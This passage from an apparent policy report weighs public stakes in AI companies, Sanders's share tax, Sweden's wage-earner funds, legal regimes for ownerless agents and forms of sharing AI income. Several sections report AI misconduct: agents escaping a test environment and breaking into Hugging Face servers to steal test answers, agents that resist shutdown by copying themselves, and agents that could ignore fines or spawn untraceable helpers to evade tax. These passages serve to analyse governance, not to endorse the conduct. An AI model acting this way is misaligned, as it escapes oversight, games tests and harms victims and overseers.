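Payments would also rise and fall with one industry. Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, even though the state's fund owns a wide mix of investments.

### OpenAI's offer and the talks with Trump

OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund two months before Sanders introduced the bill. The fund would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas in its April paper "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* described the paper as "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals".

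In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same fraction into a fund modelled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the stake at $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. If the fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, that would be $2.1 billion, or about $6 per American. If Anthropic gave 5% too, the two stakes together would pay about $17 each. For a fund of 5% stakes to pay every American $1,000 a year at the same rate, the companies would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year.

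So the offer would provide very little income, at least for now. It might still be a useful first step, because Congress or the companies could add to the fund later. The offer would also benefit OpenAI considerably if it made a 50% tax less likely. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman sought out Sanders for a private meeting just after the senator announced the 50% plan.

Trump has been enthusiastic about public shares but has not committed to an amount. On 5 June he said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his enthusiasm more to an eye for profit than to populism, and notes that the government already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies. David Sacks, who used to run Trump's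 AI policy, opposes the idea and warns that it could lead to nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

Trump's cabinet has not agreed on where the shares should go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf. If the government divided OpenAI's $42.6 billion equally among America's roughly 73 million children, each would get a one-time sum of about $580. A later Congress might find it hard to take the shares back from children, but adults would get nothing and nobody would vote the shares as a block.

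The talks had gone on for over a year by the summer without producing terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the July discussions "very preliminary" and pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have money at stake when deciding whether to limit a model's release. By early December neither side had announced a deal. The White House Accord that OpenAI signed in September concerns safety teams and auditors. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

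EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion and pay about $9 a person. The delay gives the negotiators more time to arrange a gift of shares, which is easier to do before thousands of new shareholders have bought in at a price that doesn't account for it.

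Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Votes, income or a veto

A government that wants a stake in an AI company has to decide whether it wants control rights, income rights or both, because two 5% stakes can carry very different rights.

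| Type of holding | Income for the public | Control for the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Dividends and any rise in value | Votes in proportion to the shares | Officials may use the votes for political ends |
| Non-voting shares | The same | None | The public depends on decisions other people make |
| Warrants | Only if the share price passes a set level | None until the government uses them | Worthless if the price stays low |
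| Single veto share | None | Can block a few listed decisions | Brings in no money |

Small voting stakes give little influence. If the government held 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 2.5% of the general votes, because the founders' share carries the majority. Non-voting shares would pay the government the same amount and spare officials from taking sides in every boardroom dispute. They suit a fund whose only purpose is to share income and are probably the easiest kind for a company to give away.

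A warrant is a right to buy new shares later at a price fixed today. The American government received warrants from Chrysler when it guaranteed the carmaker's loans in 1980. Chrysler recovered and bought the warrants back three years later for $311 million. An AI company could grant warrants over 5% of its shares at a price that values the company at $5 trillion. They would be worth nothing if the company were valued at $4 trillion, and roughly $150 billion if it were valued at $8 trillion. Such warrants are a windfall claim based on market value. Existing investors would accept them more readily than a gift of shares, because they would give up nothing unless they had already done extremely well.

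A government that wants control can hold a golden share, a single share that lets it veto specified decisions. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s. In 2025 the Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel, with a veto over matters such as moving the headquarters abroad. For an AI company, the veto might cover selling the weights, moving them overseas, or letting agents train a successor without human approval. The list of decisions has to be short and precise, because a broad or vague veto would let the government run the company.

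These types can be combined. A fund could hold 10% of a company in non-voting shares to earn income for the public, while a separate safety agency held one veto share. The agency would then have no dividend to lose by blocking a release, although the Treasury still would. Sanders's bill instead gives one commission both the income and the votes.

### Can Congress collect a tax in shares?

No legal mechanism for public stakes existed when Trump first spoke of them in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A voluntary gift of shares avoids most constitutional questions, though the company's directors still have to justify giving away $42.6 billion. A compulsory tax paid in shares raises two constitutional questions.

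The Constitution lets Congress tax a business activity at one rate across the country, which is called an excise. But Congress must divide a "direct" tax, such as a property tax, among the states by population, unless it is an income tax. A $7 trillion direct tax could not be collected this way, because Mississippi, with about 0.9% of Americans, would owe some $60 billion even if no AI company had ever opened an office there.

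Sanders's drafters therefore call their tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". They have some precedent. In 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a tax on doing business as a corporation, measured by the company's income, and in 1925 it upheld one measured by the value of the company's capital stock. The 1925 tax took $1 for every $1,000 of value. Sanders's rate is 50%, five hundred times as high, and opponents would say that a tax that large falls on the property itself. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on American shareholders for their share of foreign companies' undistributed income, but it deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth or unrealised gains.

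The second problem is the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. Ordinary taxes are not takings. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled against a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. A tax that companies can pay only in shares looks similar to that programme, especially as the shares come with board seats. The bill's defenders would answer that the raisin programme was meant to support prices and was never a tax, and that no shareholder has to surrender a share. Each share would still lose half its value and half its voting power.

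Letting companies pay the tax in cash instead of shares would help in court, but no company could afford to do so at a 50% rate. Half of Anthropic at its listing price is about $750 billion, or eleven years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. A smaller tax would be much safer legally, and so would taking non-voting shares, because a tax that only raises money is easier to defend. As the bill is drafted, litigation would probably last years, and the companies would have a reasonable chance of winning.

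### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closer than any other rich democracy to moving large companies into collective ownership by making them issue shares. Its main trade union confederation, LO, had long pressed for equal pay for equal work across the country, however well the employer was doing. This raised wages at weak companies and held them down at strong ones, whose owners kept the money saved on wages. In 1975, LO economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares each year worth 20% of their profits and give them to union-controlled funds.

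The money would stay in the company and only the ownership would change. A company that earned 10% of its value each year would issue 2% more shares each year, so the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. The funds would need about a century to own half of a company valued at 30 times its profits, as fast-growing technology companies often are, and they would never receive shares from a company that reported no profits. Sanders's bill avoids both problems by basing the number of shares on the size of the company.

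LO adopted the plan in 1976. The Social Democrats, its political allies, lost that year's election after 44 years in power, partly because of the funds and a dispute over nuclear energy. When they returned to office in 1982, they passed a much weaker law. Instead of issuing shares, companies paid a tax on profits above a threshold and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, so all five together could not reach a majority. The payments were to stop in 1990.

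Even this led tens of thousands of business owners and employees to protest in Stockholm in October 1983. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was himself unconvinced, and a photographer caught him in parliament writing a rude verse about the funds. The funds ended up owning only a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government won the 1991 election, abolished them and gave much of the money to research foundations.

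The funds had powerful opponents and few supporters. Employers feared them from the start because of Meidner's original design, and the weaker law didn't reassure them. Ordinary workers received no shares of their own and no yearly payment, so they lost nothing visible when the funds closed. Alaskans would notice at once if their dividend stopped. A payment of $1,000 a year would give people a similar reason to defend Sanders's fund, but a payment of $6 would not.

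## Agents without owners, and agents that hold property

If nobody owns an agent, there is no company to pay a tax in shares and nobody to apply for a licence. Lawyers and economists have proposed two opposite legal remedies: finding the agent a human owner as quickly as possible, or letting it hold property so that a court has something to take when the agent does harm.

### How an agent loses its owner

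An agent rented from a frontier developer normally stops when the customer stops paying. To outlast its owner, an agent needs its own income or a computer that somebody leaves running. Fagan gives the example of a program that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers and takes their fees. If its ownership records disappeared, the program would keep sending the newsletter and paying its bills.

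The simplest cause is carelessness, since people can lose track of an agent that carries no record of who owns it. An owner can also die, or a company can dissolve. The agent usually still has an owner on paper, because a dead person's property passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none. But the heirs may not know the agent exists, or may not have its passwords.

Other owners hide their ownership on purpose. Someone could give an agent an anonymous cryptocurrency account, remove every visible link between themselves and the agent, and secretly collect the profits without paying tax or answering for accidents. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call such agents "untethered" in their essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. They report that some platforms already offer agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch and copy themselves when anyone tries to stop them.

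Finally, an agent can start another agent that can't be traced back to it. Even with good records, the chain of agents may be too long for a court to connect the last one to a person. Cowen and Pearson also count agents whose owner is easy to name but useless to sue, such as a shell company with no money or an organisation in North Korea.

Most harmful agents so far have had an obvious owner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face knew whom it could sue, because OpenAI had built the model and run the test. Finding someone to sue would have been much harder if an anonymous hobbyist had started an agent on a modified open model and then abandoned it.

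### Finding the agent an owner

Fagan, a law professor, thinks old property rules about calves, foxes and lost wallets can settle most of these cases. If people can trace an agent to its parent, the parent's owner should own it too. Lawyers call this rule accession, and it also gives a newborn calf to the cow's owner.

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent builds an agent to search for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. The agent finds some valuable inventions but does not report them. It sets up a second company, Orphan, which uses them to sell medical software. Current law would not let an agent do this without people in charge, so Fagan assumes the law has changed. Parent should still own Orphan and everything it earns. Courts could also make Parent pay for any harm, even if it had taken reasonable care.

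Fagan admits that the comparison with calves is loose, since a calf needs its mother and a copied program does not. The stronger reason is that Parent would spend less on building useful agents if it could lose whatever they went on to create. But this reason applies only to agents worth owning. Although several people may claim an agent that earns $5 million, nobody will claim one that owes that much.

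When nobody can identify an agent's parent, who should own the agent depends on where it is. If it sits on a company's private server that outsiders cannot reach, it almost certainly came from inside the company, which should therefore own it. A public cloud provider such as Amazon did nothing to attract an agent found on its service and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Fagan would give that agent to the first person who gains decrypted access, which is the ability to read and run its code. That person could sell it to somebody with a better use for it, and would owe tax on the agent's income until then.

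Breaking into an agent on someone else's cloud account is generally a crime in the United States, and Fagan would change the law to allow it. A thief could then break into a working business's agent, delete the records that identify its owner and claim to have found it. Requiring a public notice and giving owners a few weeks to object would reduce this risk, but it would also delay the decision about custody, which Fagan wants settled as fast as possible.

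Some agents would cost more to catch than they would sell for. Suppose an agent does $200,000 of damage a year, would sell for $20,000 and costs $50,000 to capture. Nobody would capture it without a payment of at least $30,000, and the public would gain even if it paid $90,000. Fagan therefore proposes bounties from governments or charities. Declaring the state the owner would achieve little, because the state would not control the agent until somebody secured it, and rivals would have no reason to try.

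If there were a bounty for finding ownerless agents, someone could release an agent, "discover" it a month later and collect the money. The bounty would exist because such agents are hard to trace, which would also make the fraud hard to detect. A similar abuse occurred in Hanoi in 1902, when the French colonial government paid for rats' tails and some people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

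### A tax-filing service that nobody owns

Fagan's concern about tax comes from Cowen, who pointed out in 2023 that people might disown their agents and keep using their services tax-free. Fagan imagines a program with no known owner that prepares simple tax returns. Because nobody pays tax on its profits, it can undercut companies that pay tax.

Suppose a company charges $30 per return. It spends $17 on computing and sets aside $3 to compensate customers for mistakes, which leaves $10 before tax and $7.90 after the 21% American corporate tax. A secret owner who paid no tax and didn't compensate customers could make the same $7.90 by charging $24.90. Customers who saw no difference between the services would choose the cheaper one. The honest company would lose business until it closed or hid its own ownership.

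Only $2.10 of the $5.10 saving comes from tax. The other $3 comes from customers, who now bear the cost of mistakes. If the program had no owner, it would not need to make a profit and could charge $17. It would then owe no income tax even if the authorities found it. The tax argument is therefore strong against people who hide their ownership but weak against a program that belongs to nobody. The better reason to find an owner for such a program is to have someone who will fix its errors. Fagan accepts that for a service this cheap, the best owner may sometimes be the government.

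### Giving agents something to lose

Cowen and Pearson ask whether money could restrain agents that are already outside anyone's control. They offer the idea as a thought experiment and do not recommend it. They borrow it from banking law, which requires a bank's shareholders to put more of their own money at risk so that the bank will be more careful. An agent with savings might be more careful too, and its victims could at least collect the savings.

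The agent would need an identity that lasts from the offence to the punishment. This is hard because an agent is little more than a program that repeatedly calls a model. One program can call several models, and thousands of programs can call the same model. The registered name on a fine may therefore have little connection with whatever chose the harmful act. Cowen and Pearson call this the incidence problem.

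Money would also have to affect what the agent does. Cowen and Pearson expect that it usually would, because almost any goal requires computing power, which costs money. But an agent that could edit its own instructions might add one to ignore fines. A fine can also lead an agent that had avoided some act as wrong to treat the fine as a price and consider only whether the act is profitable.

Even an agent that responds perfectly to financial incentives may own too little for penalties to deter it. Suppose a shortcut would earn an agent $50,000 but has a 5% chance of doing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $250,000, so the agent should not take it. But if the agent owns only $100,000, its own expected loss is 5% of that, or $5,000, so it expects to profit from the shortcut. It would need $1 million at stake for its expected loss to match the gain, or $2 million if courts caught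 it only half the time. Compensating every victim in full would take $5 million.

Few agents could post that much, and setting the requirement too high would drive agents to countries or networks that ignore it. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, might work better. The insurer would have to charge at least $250,000 to cover this shortcut, and that price would stop the agent from taking it. But the insurer would need to estimate the risk correctly, and an agent with a bad record might abandon its legal identity and return under a new one.

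In a reply to the essay, the economist James Broughel asks how anyone can require savings of an agent that, by definition, answers to nobody. Cowen and Pearson would require the cloud and payment companies that agents depend on to refuse service to unregistered agents, as ports can refuse a ship that flies no country's flag. But if an agent must post savings before it can register, it must first earn them outside the system or borrow them.

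Broughel defends this kind of enforcement as long as lawmakers impose it openly. American regulators discredited it in the 2010s by quietly pressing banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. An agent with no owner, body or headquarters is a better target, since the companies it buys from may be the only parties a court can reach. But Broughel concludes that this enforcement would work only on agents that need lawful suppliers, and that fully untethered agents would mostly escape it. Cowen and Pearson largely agree, and expect it to catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with".

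Broughel also suggests a small fee on every transaction an agent makes. At one cent each, an agent making 1,000 transactions a day would pay $10, and one making ten million would pay $100,000. The fee would work without anyone having to identify the agent or know what it values. But it would also burden honest agents that make many transactions. A program that checks hospital bills could make as many as one that sends fraudulent invoices.

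### Companies that agents run for human owners

The A-corp avoids the hardest part of this problem by having human owners. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose in *How to Count AIs* that agents do business through such a company, which would have its own property, bank account and right to sue. A public register would name its owners. The owners would give an AI manager a master key, a secret code that can authorise anything the company may lawfully do, and the manager would issue limited digital passes to other agents.

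Suppose the insurance broker with forty agents handled claims this way. The lead agent might give each helper a pass to approve claims of up to $5,000 but not to reject any. If the twenty-third agent tried to reject a batch of valid claims, the client's computer would check its pass and refuse the order. If the lead agent had issued too broad a pass, the rejections would go through, but their signatures would show which pass authorised them, who issued it and who owned the company. The company could not argue that its helper had exceeded its orders, because anything signed with a valid pass would count as the company's own act.

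Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to sort agents into units that respond to penalties, without anyone having to decide whether forty copies are one agent or forty. The company holds the money and computing power its agents need. A manager that shared its master key with an agent pursuing different goals could lose everything and have no legal remedy, so it should give broad powers only to agents whose goals match its own. "Goals" here means only what an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, not conscious wishes.

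Two otherwise identical agents might have different instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the master key, it might let the Copenhagen agent book a taxi to the airport but not buy the plane ticket. Managers will sometimes misjudge whom to trust, and their companies will then waste money and fail. The surviving companies will mostly be those whose leading agents work toward the same goals. A fine on such a company would set back the goals of the agents running it, so they would have reason to avoid another fine.

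This argument is ingenious, but it rests on economic reasoning rather than experiments with agents. It is also weaker when humans own the company, because an owner who can withdraw all the money as a dividend leaves the agents little reason to protect that money. Arbel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a sensible owner might let the agents spend part of the company's money on their own goals, as a kind of salary, though owners might be reluctant to do so.

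Cowen and Pearson also point out that an A-corp needs a human owner, which an untethered agent lacks, and that an agent could spread its work over many A-corps, so that a fine on one hardly mattered. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration costs money and that AT&T does not create a new subsidiary for every customer, because doing so would get in the way of its work. An agent can fill in forms much faster than AT&T's lawyers, so the cost of registering would have to be the main deterrent.

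Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check beforehand whether the AI is registered, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to work through A-corps and require businesses to check the agents' credentials, with penalties for both sides.

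Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes using two companies. An AI system would handle the lower company's day-to-day operations, and that company would own assets and sign contracts. A human-controlled holding company would own the lower company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would bear the final liability. Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, would suspend the AI's powers automatically. Brensing is developing a trial version in Cyprus, where a company can serve as another company's director.

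Half of the lower company's net profit would stay in the business. The other half would pay for research, legal work and political campaigning on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of AI systems. If the company made a net profit of €1 million, up to €500,000 could go towards winning more rights for entities like the one that runs it. That is a strange provision for a company meant as a cautious experiment, and a legislature that copied the plan would do well to leave it out.

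### What the law allows

No AI system has legal personhood anywhere, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. An agent therefore cannot own a house or a bank account, but it may be able to control a company that does. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions and then resign as its last member. A widely used model law dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but Bayern thinks the founding agreement can override that, and New York's statute lets the agreement set a different period. Other lawyers dispute the whole idea, and no large business seems to depend on it.

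Several states have ruled out personhood for the AI itself. A 2022 Idaho law provides that artificial intelligence, animals, objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and certain other things.

These laws prevent an agent from owning its earnings but do not determine who does, so Idaho could adopt Fagan's rules without changing its ban. An A-corp would probably also be legal in Idaho, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, goes further. It would bar AI systems from owning property, and it would make A-corps unlawful by barring AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.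 The bill will lapse if Ohio's legislature does not pass it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

Argentina may go the other way. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May that would create a new type of company for AI-run businesses. According to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026), the bill is part of a wider reform of company law by Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, which the Senate was debating in June. It was still a bill at the start of October, when Abel (2026) judged in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* that it had more to do with some politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology than with a real business opportunity.

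The bill is less radical than Milei's talk of "non-human" companies suggests. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The promoter would therefore risk more than the owners of an A-corp, who would normally risk only what they had invested.

Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) call Milei's plan a leap into the void that would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what a court could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei answered that bankruptcy or confiscation could deter an agent that values its own survival. But the agent is separate from the company, so it might copy itself elsewhere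 and let the company go bankrupt, taking the money with it if possible.

### Hiding behind an agent

The most serious objection to letting agents hold property is that legal status for AI could let human actors "hide behind synthetic fronts", as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns. The European Parliament met the same objection after it suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, and the European Commission shelved the idea. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the proposal aimed to give victims somebody to claim from when no person was clearly at fault. The Commission also withdrew a separate directive on liability for AI in 2025, after companies resisted it. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) argues that courts can often hold developers and users liable under existing rules, without making the AI a legal person.

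The earlier shortcut, which earns $50,000 and has a 5% chance of doing $5 million of damage, shows how the shield would work if a person now owned the company.

| Type of company | Who pays once its money runs out | Example | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Normally nobody | $10,000 invested | $500 |
| Two-tier company | The holding company, up to what it owns | $200,000 in the holding company | $10,000 |
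| Argentina's bill | The promoter, without limit | $300,000 of savings | $15,000 |

In every case the owner would be better off taking the shortcut. Even with unlimited liability, a promoter can lose no more than they own, so a clever fraudster would choose a promoter who owns nothing. An agent could do the same by paying a poor person to open an account for it.

Courts can sometimes make owners pay personally, for example when the owners have left a company with far too little money to cover its risks. Arbel and colleagues want judges to do this readily, and would accept unlimited liability if experience shows that owners are abusing the form. Brensing relies on the same power to reach the people behind the holding company. But the victim has to go to court first, and by then the owner may have spent the money. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better under all three arrangements,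 because the insurer would pay and would want to see the agent's record before the agent started work.

Banning agents from owning property does not remove the shield either. People already hide behind ordinary companies, and someone who secretly runs an "ownerless" agent gets the same protection without registering anything. A victim is better off suing an A-corp with $10,000 than an anonymous program with no known assets. But victims are worse off if a developer that would otherwise have paid in full can move its riskiest agents into A-corps. A legislature could prevent that by making the A-corp liable in addition to the people already liable, not instead of them.

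### Taxing agents that save

A government could tax an agent's company like any other. Arbel and colleagues think such a tax might do less damage than a tax on people, since an agent has no obvious taste for leisure and would not respond by working less. Fagan objects that an agent with legal status could still evade tax, just as a dishonest human owner could, by starting untraceable helpers, letting them earn undeclared income and collecting it from them later.

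Taxing computing power would avoid some of these problems. In the tax-filing example, a tax of a little over 12% on the $17 of computing would raise the missing $2.10. Cloud companies could collect it from every customer, and registered businesses could deduct it from the income tax they owe, so only unregistered customers would pay more. The tax would miss an agent running on a private computer in a basement, but the limited space would restrict how large a business the agent could run.

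Tax would slow the growth of an agent's savings but not stop it. An agent that started with $100,000, earned 20% a year and spent nothing would have about $24 million after 30 years, or $8 million if it paid 21% tax on its profits. A person with that much would probably spend some of it and would eventually die, but an agent might do neither. Cowen and Pearson worry that the most money-hungry agents would end up with the most power. They also give a reason to doubt the 20% return: competition among agents would push down the price of their work and push up the price of computing.

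Britain's Parliament faced a similar fear in 1797, when the banker Peter Thellusson left about £600,000 to grow untouched until every descendant alive at his death had died. People calculated that the fortune could become large enough to threaten the state, and in 1800 Parliament limited how long later wills could let income accumulate. When the heirs finally received the money, about sixty years after his death, legal fees and poor management had consumed most of the growth. An agent might manage the money better, so a legislature that lets agents save should set a similar time limit before they start.

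## Who should receive the gains, and what the agents should work for

A tax on agents' savings, a gift of shares and a windfall claim would all raise money, but a government would still have to decide who should get it and in what form. It could send everyone a cheque, pay for healthcare and public transport, keep the assets in a public fund, or give each person shares. It would also have to decide whether people abroad should benefit, and whether AI agents should do anything for the public besides earn money.

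### Cash, services, funds and personal capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares these forms by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself, as well as over its income. It leaves aside how the government raises the money and how much.

Universal basic income would regularly pay everyone cash. Universal basic services would make essentials free, including food and housing, which even Norway and Sweden do not provide free to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund would pay out what its assets earn. Universal basic capital would give people assets, such as shares in AI companies, and might limit their right to sell them.

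The table follows Trammell and Ho's order, from least citizen control over capital to most. They don't include free services in that order, but services would give citizens about as little control as cash does.

| Form | What each person gets | Control over the capital | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever donors choose to give | None | Donors may or may not keep giving |
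| Basic income | Cash | Votes for politicians who tax and regulate companies | The government may lose the tax |
| Free services | Health care, transport, perhaps food and housing | The same | The same |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend, or services that the fund pays for | The government votes the shares | The fund still receives dividends |
| Personal capital | Shares and dividends | Each person votes their own shares | Each person still receives dividends |
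| Personal capital with off switches | Machines and their earnings | Each owner can stop their own machines | The switch helps only if it still reaches the machine |

Among existing public funds, Alaska's pays cash, while Norway's supports public services. According to the British magazine Prospect, Norway's fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

The order also has exceptions. Sanders's commission would vote half the shares in every large AI company as a block. If the government instead divided $7 trillion of shares among 340 million people, each would get about $20,600 worth, and many would not bother to vote. Citizens might then have less influence over the companies than they would through the commission. Trammell and Ho accept that an assertive public fund could give citizens more control than scattered personal holdings.

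Philanthropy could be larger than its place in the table suggests. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value, its board could add 2% of the shares to the 5% already set aside for public benefit. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, estimates that the co-founders' pledges and a scheme to match employees' gifts bring the total to roughly 20% of the company. That would be worth $300 billion at the listing price, about seven times the stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government. But nobody outside the company has a right to the money, and the recipients get no say in the business.

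The last row is a thought experiment in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment, with a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho argue that workers, who can stop production today by striking, would lose that power if robots did all the work, and that these devices would restore it. They concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and that a bad design would carry immense risks.

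The switches might work less well against recursive agents than strikes did against factory owners. If 30% of citizens shut down their machines, agents running on the other 70% could build replacements. Meanwhile, the protesters would lose their machines' earnings, as strikers lose their wages. A hacker who broke into the system could also stop everyone's machines at once. Forethought's plan gives similar switches to nine governments, which would be easier to secure but would not protect citizens from their own government.

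### Why give people capital instead of cash?

The case for giving people more than cash starts from the concern that governments may eventually stop supporting workers if employers no longer need them. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, when employers needed skilled workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every rich country makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. These payments are good evidence that working voters will support people who don't work, but weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works. Today's taxpayers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of AI companies would have no such reason to expect to need the payments one day.

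Even so, someone who wanted more security than a monthly payment provides could use the money to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway. One is that people may save too little or invest badly, especially if they are used to living on wages. Russia's experience supports this. In 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a little cash, and a small group of investors ended up with much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would have prevented that, but it would also have kept people from using their shares in an emergency.

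Another reason is that concentrated ownership could harm people who had no part in the sale. The richest owners of self-copying drones might use them to gain political power. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects the owners' neighbours too. Someone who sells their shares gets all the cash but bears only a tiny part of the political damage, so too many people would sell.

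The remaining reason is scale. A large fund can invest in private companies that turn away small savers, and it can vote its shares together. The state could also install off switches more cheaply than millions of small shareholders. But a single large fund could concentrate power, which is a reason to spread the shares out instead. A government that wants both scale and dispersed power would need a fund that invests centrally but lets each citizen decide how to cast their share of the votes.

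Cash lets people act on what they know about their own circumstances. Someone who pays 20% interest on a credit card gains more by clearing the debt than by owning shares that return 7%. People who distrust the government can put the payment into shares or a family farm, while those who trust it can spend everything and wait for the next payment. Cash is the better choice for people who are poor now, but capital makes more sense as insurance against the risk that the government stops paying in thirty years.

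### A levy on automated work

Most proposals for sharing AI income lack a method for measuring how much AI earned. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with a complete design for what they call social automation funds.

Every agent or robot above a certain size would have a "passport" that records its owner, location, type of work, energy and computing use, output, safety class and underlying model. The machine would have no legal rights, and the company that benefits from its work would pay whatever is owed. For the forty rented agents, the insurance broker would presumably pay, even though the developer owns the model.

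A ledger would then divide the value of each job among human labour, AI, robots, data and other capital. One method is to run the job without the AI and measure how much worse the result is. Another is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. Suppose a clerk alone could process $4,000 of claims in a week, an agent alone $2,000, and the two together $10,000.

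| | Clerk adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk joins first | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Agent joins first | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Average | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The levy would apply to the agent's $4,000. If the broker changed its software so that the agent couldn't finish anything without the clerk's approval, the agent alone would be worth zero. Its average, and therefore the taxable amount, would fall by a quarter to $3,000, even though the two would still process the same claims together. Syed and colleagues expect companies to try such tricks, for example by relabelling replacement as assistance, and want automated audits to catch them.

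In the worked example, a delivery firm replaces 70 of its 100 workers with 40 AI dispatchers and 50 robots. It produces $1 million of value in a month, of which the ledger credits 25% to AI and 30% to robots. Their combined share is $550,000, or $500,000 after running costs. The basic rate of 12% rises by 5.6 points because the firm displaced workers, then falls by 3 points for retraining 40 of them and 2 points for reducing accidents. At the resulting 12.6%, the firm owes $63,000.

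Of this, $25,200 would reduce payroll taxes to make human workers cheaper to employ, and $37,800 would go into a public wealth fund. The fund would also receive 1% to 5% of the shares of companies that get major public research grants, computing power or contracts. Its earnings would pay for a dividend to every citizen, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services.

The levy would replace lost taxes better than lost wages. If each of the 70 jobs paid $4,000 a month, the workers lost $280,000 between them, and the government lost about $43,000 in payroll tax at current American rates. The $63,000 covers the lost payroll tax but less than a quarter of the wages.

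In the example, the whole $25,200 also goes to the firm's 30 remaining workers. Each gets $840, more than the $612 of payroll tax on a $4,000 wage. Elsewhere, Syed and colleagues more sensibly spread the relief across all workers. They report that the scheme protected public revenue and reduced poverty in a simulation of 10,000 households, but they don't say by how much. They also acknowledge that the ledger would be imprecise wherever people and AI work closely together, as in software engineering, and that companies could feed it false data.

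### What Alaska's dividend did

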